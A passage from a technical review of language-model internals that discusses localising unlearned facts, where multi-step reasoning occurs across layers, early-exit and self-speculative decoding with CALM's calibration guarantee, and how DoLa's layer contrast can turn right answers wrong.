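Each unlearning method's score was the chance that it had altered a weight holding the unwanted details more than a weight elsewhere. A score of 0.5 means that the changes were unrelated to where the details were stored. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the addresses well. An "oracle" method, given the location and allowed to change only the weights there, scored 0.915.

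Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models a little further on other people's details and prompted them 200 times to see whether the forgotten addresses would come back. The addresses came back least often with the oracle. But for driver's licence and phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well, despite its imprecise changes.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues compared the true location with another one under the same unlearning method, but didn't try to recover the facts afterward. Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover them, but their oracle also used a different unlearning method from SimNPO, so its advantage may not come only from the location. An experiment that combined Lee and colleagues' control with a recovery attempt would be more conclusive than either study. It still wouldn't show whether ordinary training, which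 updates all the weights, concentrates a fact in any small set of them.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, provide evidence that suppressing an answer differs from removing a fact. They found that unlearning methods barely changed the weight vectors that encode a concept, but that disabling those vectors directly did remove the knowledge. Lee and colleagues describe this as the usual methods changing how the model retrieves knowledge rather than the part of the model that stores it.

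Properties other than location could also matter. *QR-Erase* (2026) reports a better balance when unlearning changes only the layers that carry the most task-related information, in tests that included speech. It leaves reasoning and safety-critical behaviour to future work. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) finds that, with the data and unlearning methods held fixed, models lost less of what they were meant to retain when the unwanted knowledge shared less structure with the rest. A researcher could therefore know where a fact is and still be unable to remove it without side effects, because the same weights are also used for other things.

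### Why a map of storage would not choose DoLa's layer

Suppose that someone had a perfect map showing which weights store every fact. It still wouldn't name the layer that DoLa should subtract. Let $r$ be the right answer and $w$ a wrong one, and assume that both pass the plausibility constraint. Subtracting layer $M$ puts the right answer ahead only if:

$$\frac{q_M(w)}{q_M(r)} > \frac{q_N(w)}{q_N(r)}$$

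The early readout has to favour the wrong answer over the right one more strongly than the final layer does. In the invented example about the capital of Washington State, only layer A met this condition, favouring Seattle over Olympia by 5.5 to 1, compared with 1.25 to 1 at the final layer. Where the model stores the capital is not part of the condition.

The layers that store a fact can also act on a different word from the one where the answer is read out. The lookup blocks that Guo and colleagues edited add information to the subject's vector without writing directly to the output. The answer becomes readable at the end of the prompt only many layers later, so subtracting the layer just below such a block would probably subtract a flat or meaningless readout.

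Knowing where an edit works is no more helpful, because ROME succeeded at almost every layer of GPT-J. Finding a layer worth subtracting requires using questions with known answers to measure how strongly each layer's readout favours the wrong answer.

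## Where reasoning sits in the network

Chuang and colleagues, who invented DoLa, tested it on reasoning as well as facts, and found that low layers were the best ones to subtract on reasoning tasks. They explained that those layers "lack reasoning ability", which assumes that reasoning has at least a rough location in the network.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes recall from reasoning by how much a model has to transform information. Recall retrieves a fact with little or no change, while reasoning combines or converts information, for example by calculating, comparing or drawing an inference. Most tasks need some of both.

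Researchers can record the layer at which each intermediate result of a problem appears. They can also remove or change layers and check whether this harms reasoning more than recall. As with facts, changing layers gives the stronger evidence, but only if it harms reasoning specifically. A layer doesn't count as a reasoning layer if removing it ruins all text or if it only handles digits.

### A two-step question, layer by layer

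Take the prompt "The capital of the birth country of Pablo Picasso is". The answer is Madrid, but to work it out the model first needs Spain, which the prompt doesn't mention. Researchers call Spain the bridge entity. If the model takes the two steps in order, its layers might do the following:

1. In the early layers, the vector at "Picasso" picks up facts about him, including Spain.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word, "is".
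3. In the later layers, the model looks up the capital of Spain, and "Madrid" becomes likely.

The model could also skip the first step. Picasso's painting *Guernica* hangs in Madrid, so the two names often occur together, and the model might go straight from one to the other.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this picture with a set of 82,020 two-step questions. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could answer without the name or without the first relation. They then inserted the vector from a chosen layer and word into a second prompt, which led the model to describe what the vector stood for. This method, called Patchscopes, can recover a name from early layers where the logit lens shows nothing useful.

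For questions that the models answered correctly, these are the average layers at which each entity first became readable:

| Model | Number of layers | Bridge, at the name | Bridge, at the last word | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
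| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge became readable at the name before the answer did at the last word, as the step-by-step picture predicts. The last two columns fit that picture less well, because in three models the answer appeared at the last word earlier, on average, than the bridge did. The averages cover somewhat different questions, since each includes only the cases where Patchscopes worked. It found the bridge at the name for only 46% to 75% of the correct answers. In the remaining cases, the method may have failed or the model may have reached the answer another way.

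Biran and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong although it could produce each fact separately. They suspected that the model had computed the bridge too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the second fact. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same word and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the word.

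Those percentages are upper bounds, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right capital by luck, 39% of questions would count as fixed. The successes clustered at certain depths, so luck probably doesn't explain all of them. But using the method requires knowing which pair to choose, as Biran and colleagues acknowledge.

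### When the answer comes before the steps

On questions with more steps, the final answer can become readable before the bridge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with two, three and four steps. On two-step questions, they found the usual order. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge became readable at the subject's name at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last word at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2, earlier than the first bridge, which was readable at layer 5.6.

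A model that worked strictly step by step couldn't produce the fourth result before the first. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall a lot of loosely related information at several words in parallel, and that attention in later layers selects what is needed to answer the question. When they disturbed the early layers at the last few words, GPT-J became less likely to give the right answer, so this early recall seems to influence the output. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B.

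The model may have guessed some of the early answers from the wording of the question, which is often possible when a long question ends up asking for a continent or a language. Liu and colleagues required the model to answer the whole question and every step correctly, but that doesn't rule out such guesses. The inversion was also less clear in GPT-J, where the answer to four-step questions appeared at layer 9.5, well after the first bridge at 5.4, and only 42 questions qualified.

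### Removing one layer at a time

*Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning with recall by setting all of one layer's weights to zero, so that the running vector passes through that layer almost unchanged. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing layer 23 this way cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%, though the text stayed fluent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layers that hurt accuracy when removed were 15 and 18. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%.

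The same layers were critical in the base models and in versions trained further with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model.

Removing the critical layers harms reasoning more than recall, but this doesn't have to mean that those layers do the reasoning. A mathematics solution has many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. Suppose that removing a layer lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on one-step factual questions would fall by only nine percentage points, but the chance of getting ten steps right in a row would fall from 90% to 35%. The layer would then seem to matter especially for reasoning, even though removing it did the same damage to every step.

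A later study by some of the same researchers partly rules this out. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave models 200 small arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still caused large errors, even though the model wrote no steps in which mistakes could build up.

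That result identifies the damage more precisely, but it also suggests that those layers have a simpler function than reasoning. A model that can't subtract will fail at word problems even if it interprets them correctly. In Qwen, removing layer 23 also made unbalanced brackets much more common in computer code. Many reasoning tasks require arithmetic or bracket matching, so a layer that performs either will look like a reasoning layer on any benchmark that requires it. The critical layers also varied between model families and tasks, and summarisation hardly suffered unless the removal damaged the text in general.

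The ability lost when layers are removed doesn't belong exclusively to those layers, but the others can't easily replace them. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers, then retrained the models on solutions that the intact versions had written. Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below its original 79.3%. Mistral's score recovered to only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% originally.

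### Facts low, reasoning high?

Several papers claim more broadly that lower layers hold knowledge and higher layers do the reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this with experiments that remove layers from a model. Removing the first few layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B caused the largest drops in scores on commonsense and retrieval tests. On GSM8K, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops.

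But the tests used different scoring. For commonsense and retrieval, the researchers compared the probabilities of given answers, while for GSM8K the model had to write a solution. Scoring made a large difference in their first experiment, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only the earliest layers seemed important when the researchers compared probabilities, but middle and late layers also mattered when the model had to write its answers to the same questions.

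MathQA gives a fairer comparison, because it tests mathematics but the researchers scored it by probabilities. The losses were at most 8 points and came from removing early and middle layers. Even the GSM8K results don't all place reasoning in the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, layer 6 was one of the most damaging to remove.

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, reach the same division by a different route. They prompted 15 models to answer either at once ("fast") or after written reasoning ("slow"). They defined knowledge as the accuracy of the fast answers and reasoning as the difference that slow thinking makes:

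$$\text{knowledge} = A_{\text{fast}}, \qquad \text{reasoning} = A_{\text{slow}} - A_{\text{fast}}$$

By this measure, reasoning added 19.0 points on average in mathematics and subtracted 3.0 in political science. The measure is useful for deciding when to ask for written reasoning, but it is a poor definition for finding where reasoning happens. A model that answers the Picasso question immediately may have taken two steps internally, but its success would count entirely as knowledge.

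Yang and colleagues assigned knowledge to the lower layers and reasoning to the higher ones by comparing the model's internal states under the two kinds of prompt, without removing any layers. Such comparisons can pick up differences in the prompts themselves, as Wang and colleagues found with 24 benchmarks and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how many entries of each layer's vector were close to zero, and at first this measure seemed to distinguish between benchmarks in the lower layers. When they added "Answer:" as a final line to every prompt, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably. With or without that line, the lower layers showed no statistically significant difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks.

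Other researchers locate reasoning in the middle layers. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these layers turn information about particular words into more abstract rules, while the outer layers mostly preserve and pass on information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) also places multi-step reasoning in intermediate layers, and places facts in shallow ones.

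*Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) provides evidence that reasoning sits in the deep layers. Researchers trained the 32-layer Phi-3-4B on misleading rules. When they updated only the shallow layers, the model learned the training examples but largely failed to apply the rules to word problems. This evidence has the same weakness as the fact-editing experiments, because the layers that can learn a new rule may not be the ones that apply the old rules.

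### Swapping and repeating layers

Swapping parts between two related models avoids deleting anything. Song and colleagues used LLaMA-3.1-8B and a version that had learned to reason better from DeepSeek-R1's output. They took the matrix that writes one layer's attention output to the running vector from the original model and put it in the better one. Replacing this matrix in early or middle layers lowered the GSM8K score by up to 6 points, while replacing it in later layers had comparatively little effect. This result fits poorly with the claim in the paper's summary that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. However, a hybrid model can do badly just because its parts don't match.

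Repeating layers tests whether more of the same computation helps. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) runs a chosen range of layers several times without retraining and reports modest but consistent gains. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares six blocks of four layers in models adapted to repeat one of them. Repeating the third or fourth block usually worked best, and the third was often ahead on reasoning tasks.

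The middle layers seem to work as a group. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) reports that repeating layers 9 to 17 of a 28-layer model as a block raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0% to 78.7%. Repeating each layer on its own before going on to the next gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Earlier layers in the block apparently benefit from the output of later ones, much as in back-patching. Repeating layers 10 to 16 worked almost as well, so the block doesn't have sharp edges. The useful unit is therefore a broad region, a much less precise location than DoLa needs when it picks one layer per token.

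### Moving a skill with a vector

A more ambitious test of location is to copy a skill from one prompt to another. Given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Spain:", a model will usually continue with "Madrid". The examples establish that the task is to name capitals, the skill needed for the second step of the Picasso question. Researchers have tried to capture that task in a single vector and add the vector to a prompt with no examples.

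A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, which researchers choose by measuring each head's effect on the answer. They add it to the running vector at one layer $\ell$, with a strength $\lambda$:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \lambda \sum_{\text{chosen heads}} \bar{a}$$

A task vector is simpler than a function vector. It is the model's whole internal vector at one layer after the model has read the examples, and it replaces the corresponding vector in the new prompt. Both methods assume that the vector will work at some layer, and function vectors also assume that a small set of heads encodes the skill.

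Da Silva and colleagues tested these assumptions in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. For each combination of model and task, they compared the best result with what the model achieved after seeing five examples. This is the percentage of combinations that reached each level:

| Method | At least half of the five-example score | At least 90% | All of it |
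|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even the default rows use the best layer for each combination, so a user who had to choose a layer in advance would do worse. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond at any layer.

The number of heads needed also varied. In GPT-J, the model used to develop function vectors, performance levelled off after about 10 heads. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. In this model, that skill does not seem to be confined to a small location. Other tasks, such as translating into English, worked with few heads, so some skills may be more concentrated than others.

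These are simple word-to-word tasks rather than chains of reasoning. If even naming a capital doesn't happen at a fixed layer across models, there is little reason to expect that reasoning in general does.

### Reasoning spread over written tokens

Where reasoning happens is more complicated when a model writes out its steps. Suppose it begins its answer with "Picasso was born in Spain. The capital of Spain is". "Spain" is now part of the text, so it enters the network again at the bottom, and the early layers can look up its capital. The model no longer has to find the bridge early enough to leave layers for the second step. Back-patching achieved the same thing by intervening in the network, and Biran and colleagues expect writing out the steps to work far better.

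The second step now happens in a different place, although the weights and the question are the same. Each new token passes through every layer, so a 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens applies a layer 3,200 times. A reasoning step happens at a particular token and layer, and its result may reach the next step only through the text. Removing a layer removes it at every token, so a lower score isn't enough to tell which step depended on that layer.

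Wang and colleagues found signs of this division of work. They trained probes to pick out the correct option before a model wrote anything. On two sets of knowledge questions, the probes became increasingly accurate in the middle and later layers of three models. On logic and mathematics questions, they did little better than always choosing the most common answer in Llama and OLMo, and moderately better in Qwen. The probes may have missed correct answers that were present in another form, but it is also plausible that the models hadn't worked them out yet. Consistent with this, prompting for written reasoning raised the reasoning scores of 14 out of 16 models.

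### Do the low layers lack reasoning ability?

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K and StrategyQA, both of which use written reasoning. They compared it with ordinary contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a separate model, LLaMA-7B. On StrategyQA, LLaMA-13B scored 66.6% by itself, 60.3% with contrastive decoding and 67.6% with DoLa. They suggest that LLaMA-7B can reason to some extent, so subtracting its predictions removes some of the larger model's reasoning, whereas subtracting those of the larger model's own low layers, as DoLa does, doesn't.

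This probably misdescribes what the low layers do. The low bucket for a 32-layer model covers layers 0 to 15, and in LLaMA 2 7B the first step of a two-step question was readable at about layer 9. The swaps and removals also showed that some early and middle layers affected mathematics scores.

The early readouts may well show no reasoning, which is a different claim. Gupta and colleagues found mostly common words in them. But a lack of reasoning doesn't make a readout worth subtracting, since a flat readout, which gives every word roughly the same probability, lacks reasoning too.

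The low bucket could score best in validation simply because subtracting its layers does less harm, even if those layers reveal nothing about reasoning. Suppose the next number in a solution should be 14, and the final layer gives it a probability of 0.8, with 0.1 for 12. Both pass the plausibility constraint. If a high layer already gives 14 a probability of 0.7 and 12 only 0.05, the ratios of final-layer to high-layer probability are about 1.1 for 14 and 2 for 12, so subtracting that layer makes the model write 12. Subtracting a low layer that gives both numbers similar probabilities leaves 14 ahead.

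Later results only partly fit this explanation. In GSM8K tests by He and colleagues, the low half of the layers clearly beat the high half for only one of three models. A direct test would replace the low layer's predictions with a uniform distribution while keeping the plausibility constraint and repetition penalty. If the reasoning scores stayed the same, the low layer's predictions would have contributed nothing.

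## Stopping early to save computation, and how exit errors are checked

Unlike DoLa, early exit saves computation by skipping the later layers when a token seems easy to predict. Words such as "the" are likely candidates, since Gupta and colleagues found that predictions of these words settle many layers earlier than predictions of the first word of a factual answer. An early prediction is good enough for this purpose if it matches what the full model would have produced.

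### Confident Adaptive Language Modeling

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, worked out a method, CALM, on a version of T5 with eight decoder layers. They trained every layer to predict the next token. After each layer, CALM computes a confidence score and stops if the score reaches a threshold. They tried three scores:

- the gap between the two highest probabilities in the early readout
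- the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the layer, since a vector that has stopped changing may be finished
- the output of a small classifier that predicts whether the early top token matches the final one

The probability gap generally needed the fewest layers for a given quality, but it requires running the output head, which takes relatively more computation in small models. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that one test takes as much computation as 9.2 layers in a 24-layer model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.4 layers in a 28-layer model with 7 billion.

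An early mistake can derail more of the text than a late one, so CALM starts with a stricter threshold and relaxes it as the text grows. For a base threshold $\lambda$, the threshold at token $t$ is:

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-\tau t/N}$$

Here $N$ is the maximum length and $\tau$ sets how fast the threshold falls.

Exiting early can also leave later tokens without vectors they need. Attention at layer 6 uses the layer-5 vectors of all earlier tokens, but a token that exited at layer 2 has none. CALM copies the layer-2 vector into the skipped layers. To test this, Schuster and colleagues made the exit decisions perfect, stopping at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's. The model used an average of 1.53 of its eight layers, and its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model, so the copying did little harm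 in this model. The newer *River-LLM* (2026) produces the missing vectors as part of the exit computation.

### Calibrating the threshold

CALM's main contribution is a way to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The user picks a measure $D$ of how much two texts differ, from 0 to 1, a tolerance $\delta$ and an error probability $\epsilon$. The guarantee is:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[D(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{full}})\big] \le \delta\Big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

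In words, the early-exit text will differ from the full model's by at most $\delta$ on average, and the calibration will fail to ensure this with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The procedure is:

1. Collect $n$ prompts of the kind the system will receive, and generate the full model's answers.
2. Starting from a high threshold, generate early-exit answers and compute their average difference $\hat{E}$ from the full ones.
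3. Compute $p = e^{-2n(\delta-\hat{E})^2}$, or 1 if $\hat{E}$ exceeds $\delta$. This bounds the chance of seeing an average this low if the true average were above $\delta$.
4. If $p \le \epsilon$, lower the threshold and repeat. At the first failure, go back to the last threshold that passed, or to the full model if none did.

With $\delta = 0.10$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, a threshold passes only if the measured difference is at most 0.045 when tested on 500 prompts, or 0.083 on 5,000. In practice, Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter bound, which allows the measured difference to be closer to $\delta$.

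Nobody has to label the prompts, because the full model supplies the reference answers. A second version of the guarantee uses human-written references and limits how much worse the early-exit text scores against them than the full model's text does.

At $\epsilon = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.25, the model wrote news summaries with 2.62 layers per token and ran 2.57 times as fast as the full model. At a tolerance of 0.10, it needed 5.73 layers per token and ran 1.41 times as fast.

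The guarantee holds only if the calibration prompts and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) relies on the same assumption. Kaplan's measurements suggest that a change of topic or language could badly break the guarantee. Using a trained readout halfway up Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable. A token was acceptable if it was among the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability. The threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. A developer who calibrated on arithmetic would therefore let through far too many bad tokens in Chinese.

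The guarantee also covers only the average, so a tolerance of 0.10 allows 5% of answers to be completely different if the others differ by no more than about 0.05. The guarantee depends on $D$ too, because a measure of word overlap barely changes when a single digit is wrong.

### Matching tokens, wrong answers

Kaplan showed how serious that last problem can be. Three models solved 60 arithmetic problems, first with all their layers and then with the option of exiting halfway whenever the readout's confidence passed a threshold. These are the numbers of correct answers:

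| Model | All layers | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 12 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 28 | 40 |

For Qwen2.5-7B at the lower threshold, 87.4% of the early tokens were acceptable, the highest share among seven kinds of text, yet the model got 48 of the 60 answers wrong. A solution was about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those contained the result, so errors in those five barely changed the average. The measure is also loosest just before a digit, where several digits may be among the likely tokens. When asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the early-exit system wrote "Miles: 1000" after a sensible-looking introduction.

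Averaging over tokens hid the failure. Comparing final answers with the full model's correct answers, which were already available, revealed it immediately.

The full model still has to run on the uncertain tokens. When Kaplan took every token from layer 12 of a 24-layer model, the text stayed coherent for only about eight tokens. Errors build up because the readout is least reliable on text that already contains them.

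### Drafting with early layers and checking with the rest

Another approach checks every token from an early exit against the full model before accepting it. The check needs all the layers, but it can still save time if it covers several tokens at once. Generating one token at a time leaves the processor mostly idle while the model's weights arrive from memory, so checking several tokens together takes little longer than checking one.

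*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) pairs a large model with a small one. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass. If the small model gives a drafted token probability $q$ and the large model gives it $p$, the system keeps the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement, with each candidate token's probability proportional to $\max(0, p-q)$.

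This rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the small model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.6 and "Olympia" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The system keeps a drafted "Seattle" half the time and otherwise replaces it with "Olympia". It therefore outputs "Seattle" with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the large model.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) replaces the small model with the large model's own early layers, which makes the method self-speculative. The first $E$ layers draft $w$ tokens, and the remaining layers check them together, reusing the vectors the early layers have already computed. With greedy decoding, the system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one that differs from the full model's choice, and replaces that one with the full model's token.

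Take a 32-layer model that drafts four tokens with its first eight layers. Drafting takes 4 × 8 = 32 layer-steps and the check takes 24, for a total of 56. Assume that each draft has an 80% chance of matching, given that the previous ones did. The round always yields a first token, because the check corrects a wrong draft. It yields a second if the first draft matched, a third if the first two did, and so on:

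$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 = 2.95 \text{ tokens}$$

Ordinary decoding would need 2.95 × 32 = 94.5 layer-steps for these, so the speed-up is 94.5/56, or about 1.69. In general, with an acceptance rate $\alpha$ and $L$ layers in total, it is:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{L\,(1-\alpha^w)}{(1-\alpha)\,(wE + L - E)}$$

*SpecBound* (Wen and Feng, 2026) gives a more cautious formula that counts only accepted drafts, not the corrected token. The result for this example is 1.35. Both formulas leave out the computation for the output head.

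The choice of layer now affects only speed, and the text stays the same. If exiting at layer 16 raised the acceptance rate to 90%, the speed-up would fall to 1.38, because each draft would take twice as much computation. If the acceptance rate at layer 8 were only 30%, the method would run at 0.81 times the ordinary speed.

Early layers of ordinary models draft badly, so Elhoushi and colleagues trained models whose early layers draft better. They randomly skipped layers during training, the later ones more often, and trained the shared output head to predict tokens from every layer. With Llama 2 7B, drafting from layer 8 made news summarisation 1.86 times as fast. The summaries' overlap score was 0.078, compared with 0.079 for ordinary decoding. Exiting at layer 8 without the check gave a score of 0.012.

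However, the check compares drafts with the retrained model, so it does not reproduce the original model's answers, and retraining can lower accuracy. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 60.5% after retraining, even with all layers running.

### Successors to LayerSkip

Much of the later work is about choosing the exit layer and the number of drafts. Zhu, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Dynamic Exits for LLMs with Reinforcement Learning*, tested LayerSkip on Llama 2 7B with the exit fixed at layer 4 and the number of drafts fixed at four. The speed-up was 1.22 on news summarisation and 2.47 on TOPv2, a set of spoken-style commands to parse. They then trained a small network, LEDE, to choose both settings from the early readout's confidence. LEDE raised the speed-up on summarisation to 2.64 but lowered it on TOPv2 to 2.23, so it helped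 mainly where the fixed settings had worked poorly.

Wen and Feng found that early layers are often confident in wrong predictions. SpecBound therefore divides the logits at layer $\ell$ by $1 + a(1-\ell/L)$ before testing confidence, which flattens the probability distributions from the earliest layers most. It also stops drafting when a token can't exit by a set layer. It leaves the original weights unchanged but needs extra trained output heads. Overall, it made Vicuna-7B 2.15 times as fast. *HiSpec* (2025) adds a check at a middle layer to reject bad drafts with little computation, while the final layer still determines which tokens are accepted.

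Some methods need no training because they draft tokens by skipping selected layers. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) lists speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.7 times for two of these, CLaSp and SWIFT. It also notes that such methods assume a stack of similar layers, which newer hybrid architectures don't have.

### Do newer models leave less room?

Elhoushi and colleagues also measured how well unmodified models predict from their middle layer. Lower perplexity is better, and the other two columns are percentages of correct answers:

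| Model and layer | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, layer 32 (last) | 4.32 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 1,900 | 38.9 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 32 (last) | 5.63 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | 110,000 | 27.6 | 0.0 |

Multiple-choice scores hide much of the damage, since the model chooses among only four options. Measured by perplexity, Llama 3's middle layer predicts text about as well as a uniform guess over the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that longer training is the cause. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on increasing amounts of text, its last layer improved while its middle layer got much worse.

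Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, compared several generations directly. Their system knew the final logits in advance and exited once the current layer's logits were similar enough to them. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while costing no more than about five points of accuracy. These are the shares of layers skipped:

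| Model | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Llama 3 and 4 leave less room for early exit than Llama 2, but gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest models, leaves the most. It does so although it is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its weights for each token, and Wei and colleagues concluded from other comparisons that such models are less suited to early exit. They present these figures as an upper bound, but the bound applies only to this exit rule. A rule that required only the top token to match might skip more layers.

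The results also apply to readouts without special training. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) reports that in many open-weight models the vector changes abruptly at the last layer, which could make earlier layers hard to read even when they hold useful information. Kaplan's trained readouts gave acceptable tokens 62% of the time at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, 69% at layer 16 and 79% at layer 21. The estimated speed-up fell from 1.45 to 1.26 between layers 10 and 21, because later exits save less computation. Early exit can therefore still save some computation in newer models if developers train for it, although the arithmetic results show that "acceptable" can be a weak standard.

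### Why contrastive decoding has no such check

A system that exits early for speed is meant to reproduce the full model's output, so any difference counts as an error. Developers can measure these differences in advance, as CALM does, or catch them at every token, as LayerSkip does. They can also use the differences as a training signal. LEDE's training rewarded drafts that matched the final layer's token and penalized those that didn't, without human labels. Zhang and colleagues needed GPT-4o to mark false statements before they could train ActLCD to decide when to contrast layers.

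DoLa is meant to change some of the full model's answers. Suppose the final layer ranks "Seattle" highest as the capital of Washington State. Speculative decoding, which is meant only to speed up the full model, will correctly reject an early draft of "Olympia" and write "Seattle", but DoLa should write "Olympia". If the final layer already ranks "Olympia" highest and DoLa writes "Tacoma", DoLa has introduced an error. In both cases, a comparison with the full model shows only that DoLa changed the answer, so telling the correction from the error requires knowing the capital.

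Developers could calibrate a contrast on questions with known answers, much as CALM's second guarantee uses human-written references. That would limit the average harm on similar questions but wouldn't check any particular new answer. A badly chosen layer in LayerSkip slows the system, which the developer can see from the rejected drafts. In DoLa, a badly chosen layer can change a correct answer to a false one without any sign in the output.

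## What an unreliable layer choice means for safe use

A decoding method that corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right ones wrong leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, but anyone who relied on those ten right answers is worse off. The average gains reported for DoLa don't show how many right answers it made wrong.

### Right answers kept and lost

Huang and colleagues counted gains and losses separately for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. For each model they took 200 factual questions that it had answered correctly with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and 200 that it had answered wrongly with the same confidence. They then tried 24 settings for subtracting an earlier layer. Recovery is the share of wrong answers that a setting put right, and retention is the share of right answers that stayed right. They accepted a setting only if its retention was at least 97%. They published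 eight of the 24 (“normalized” presumably means that they applied layer normalization before reading the early layer):

| Model | Layer subtracted | Readout and strength | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | raw, 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31 of 32 | normalized, 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 32 | normalized, 0.5 | 7 | 23 | 88.5% |
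| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | normalized, 0.5 | 22 | 16 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | normalized, 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35 of 36 | raw, 0.2 | 2 | 198 | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 of 36 | normalized, 0.5 | 8 | 89 | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | raw, 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

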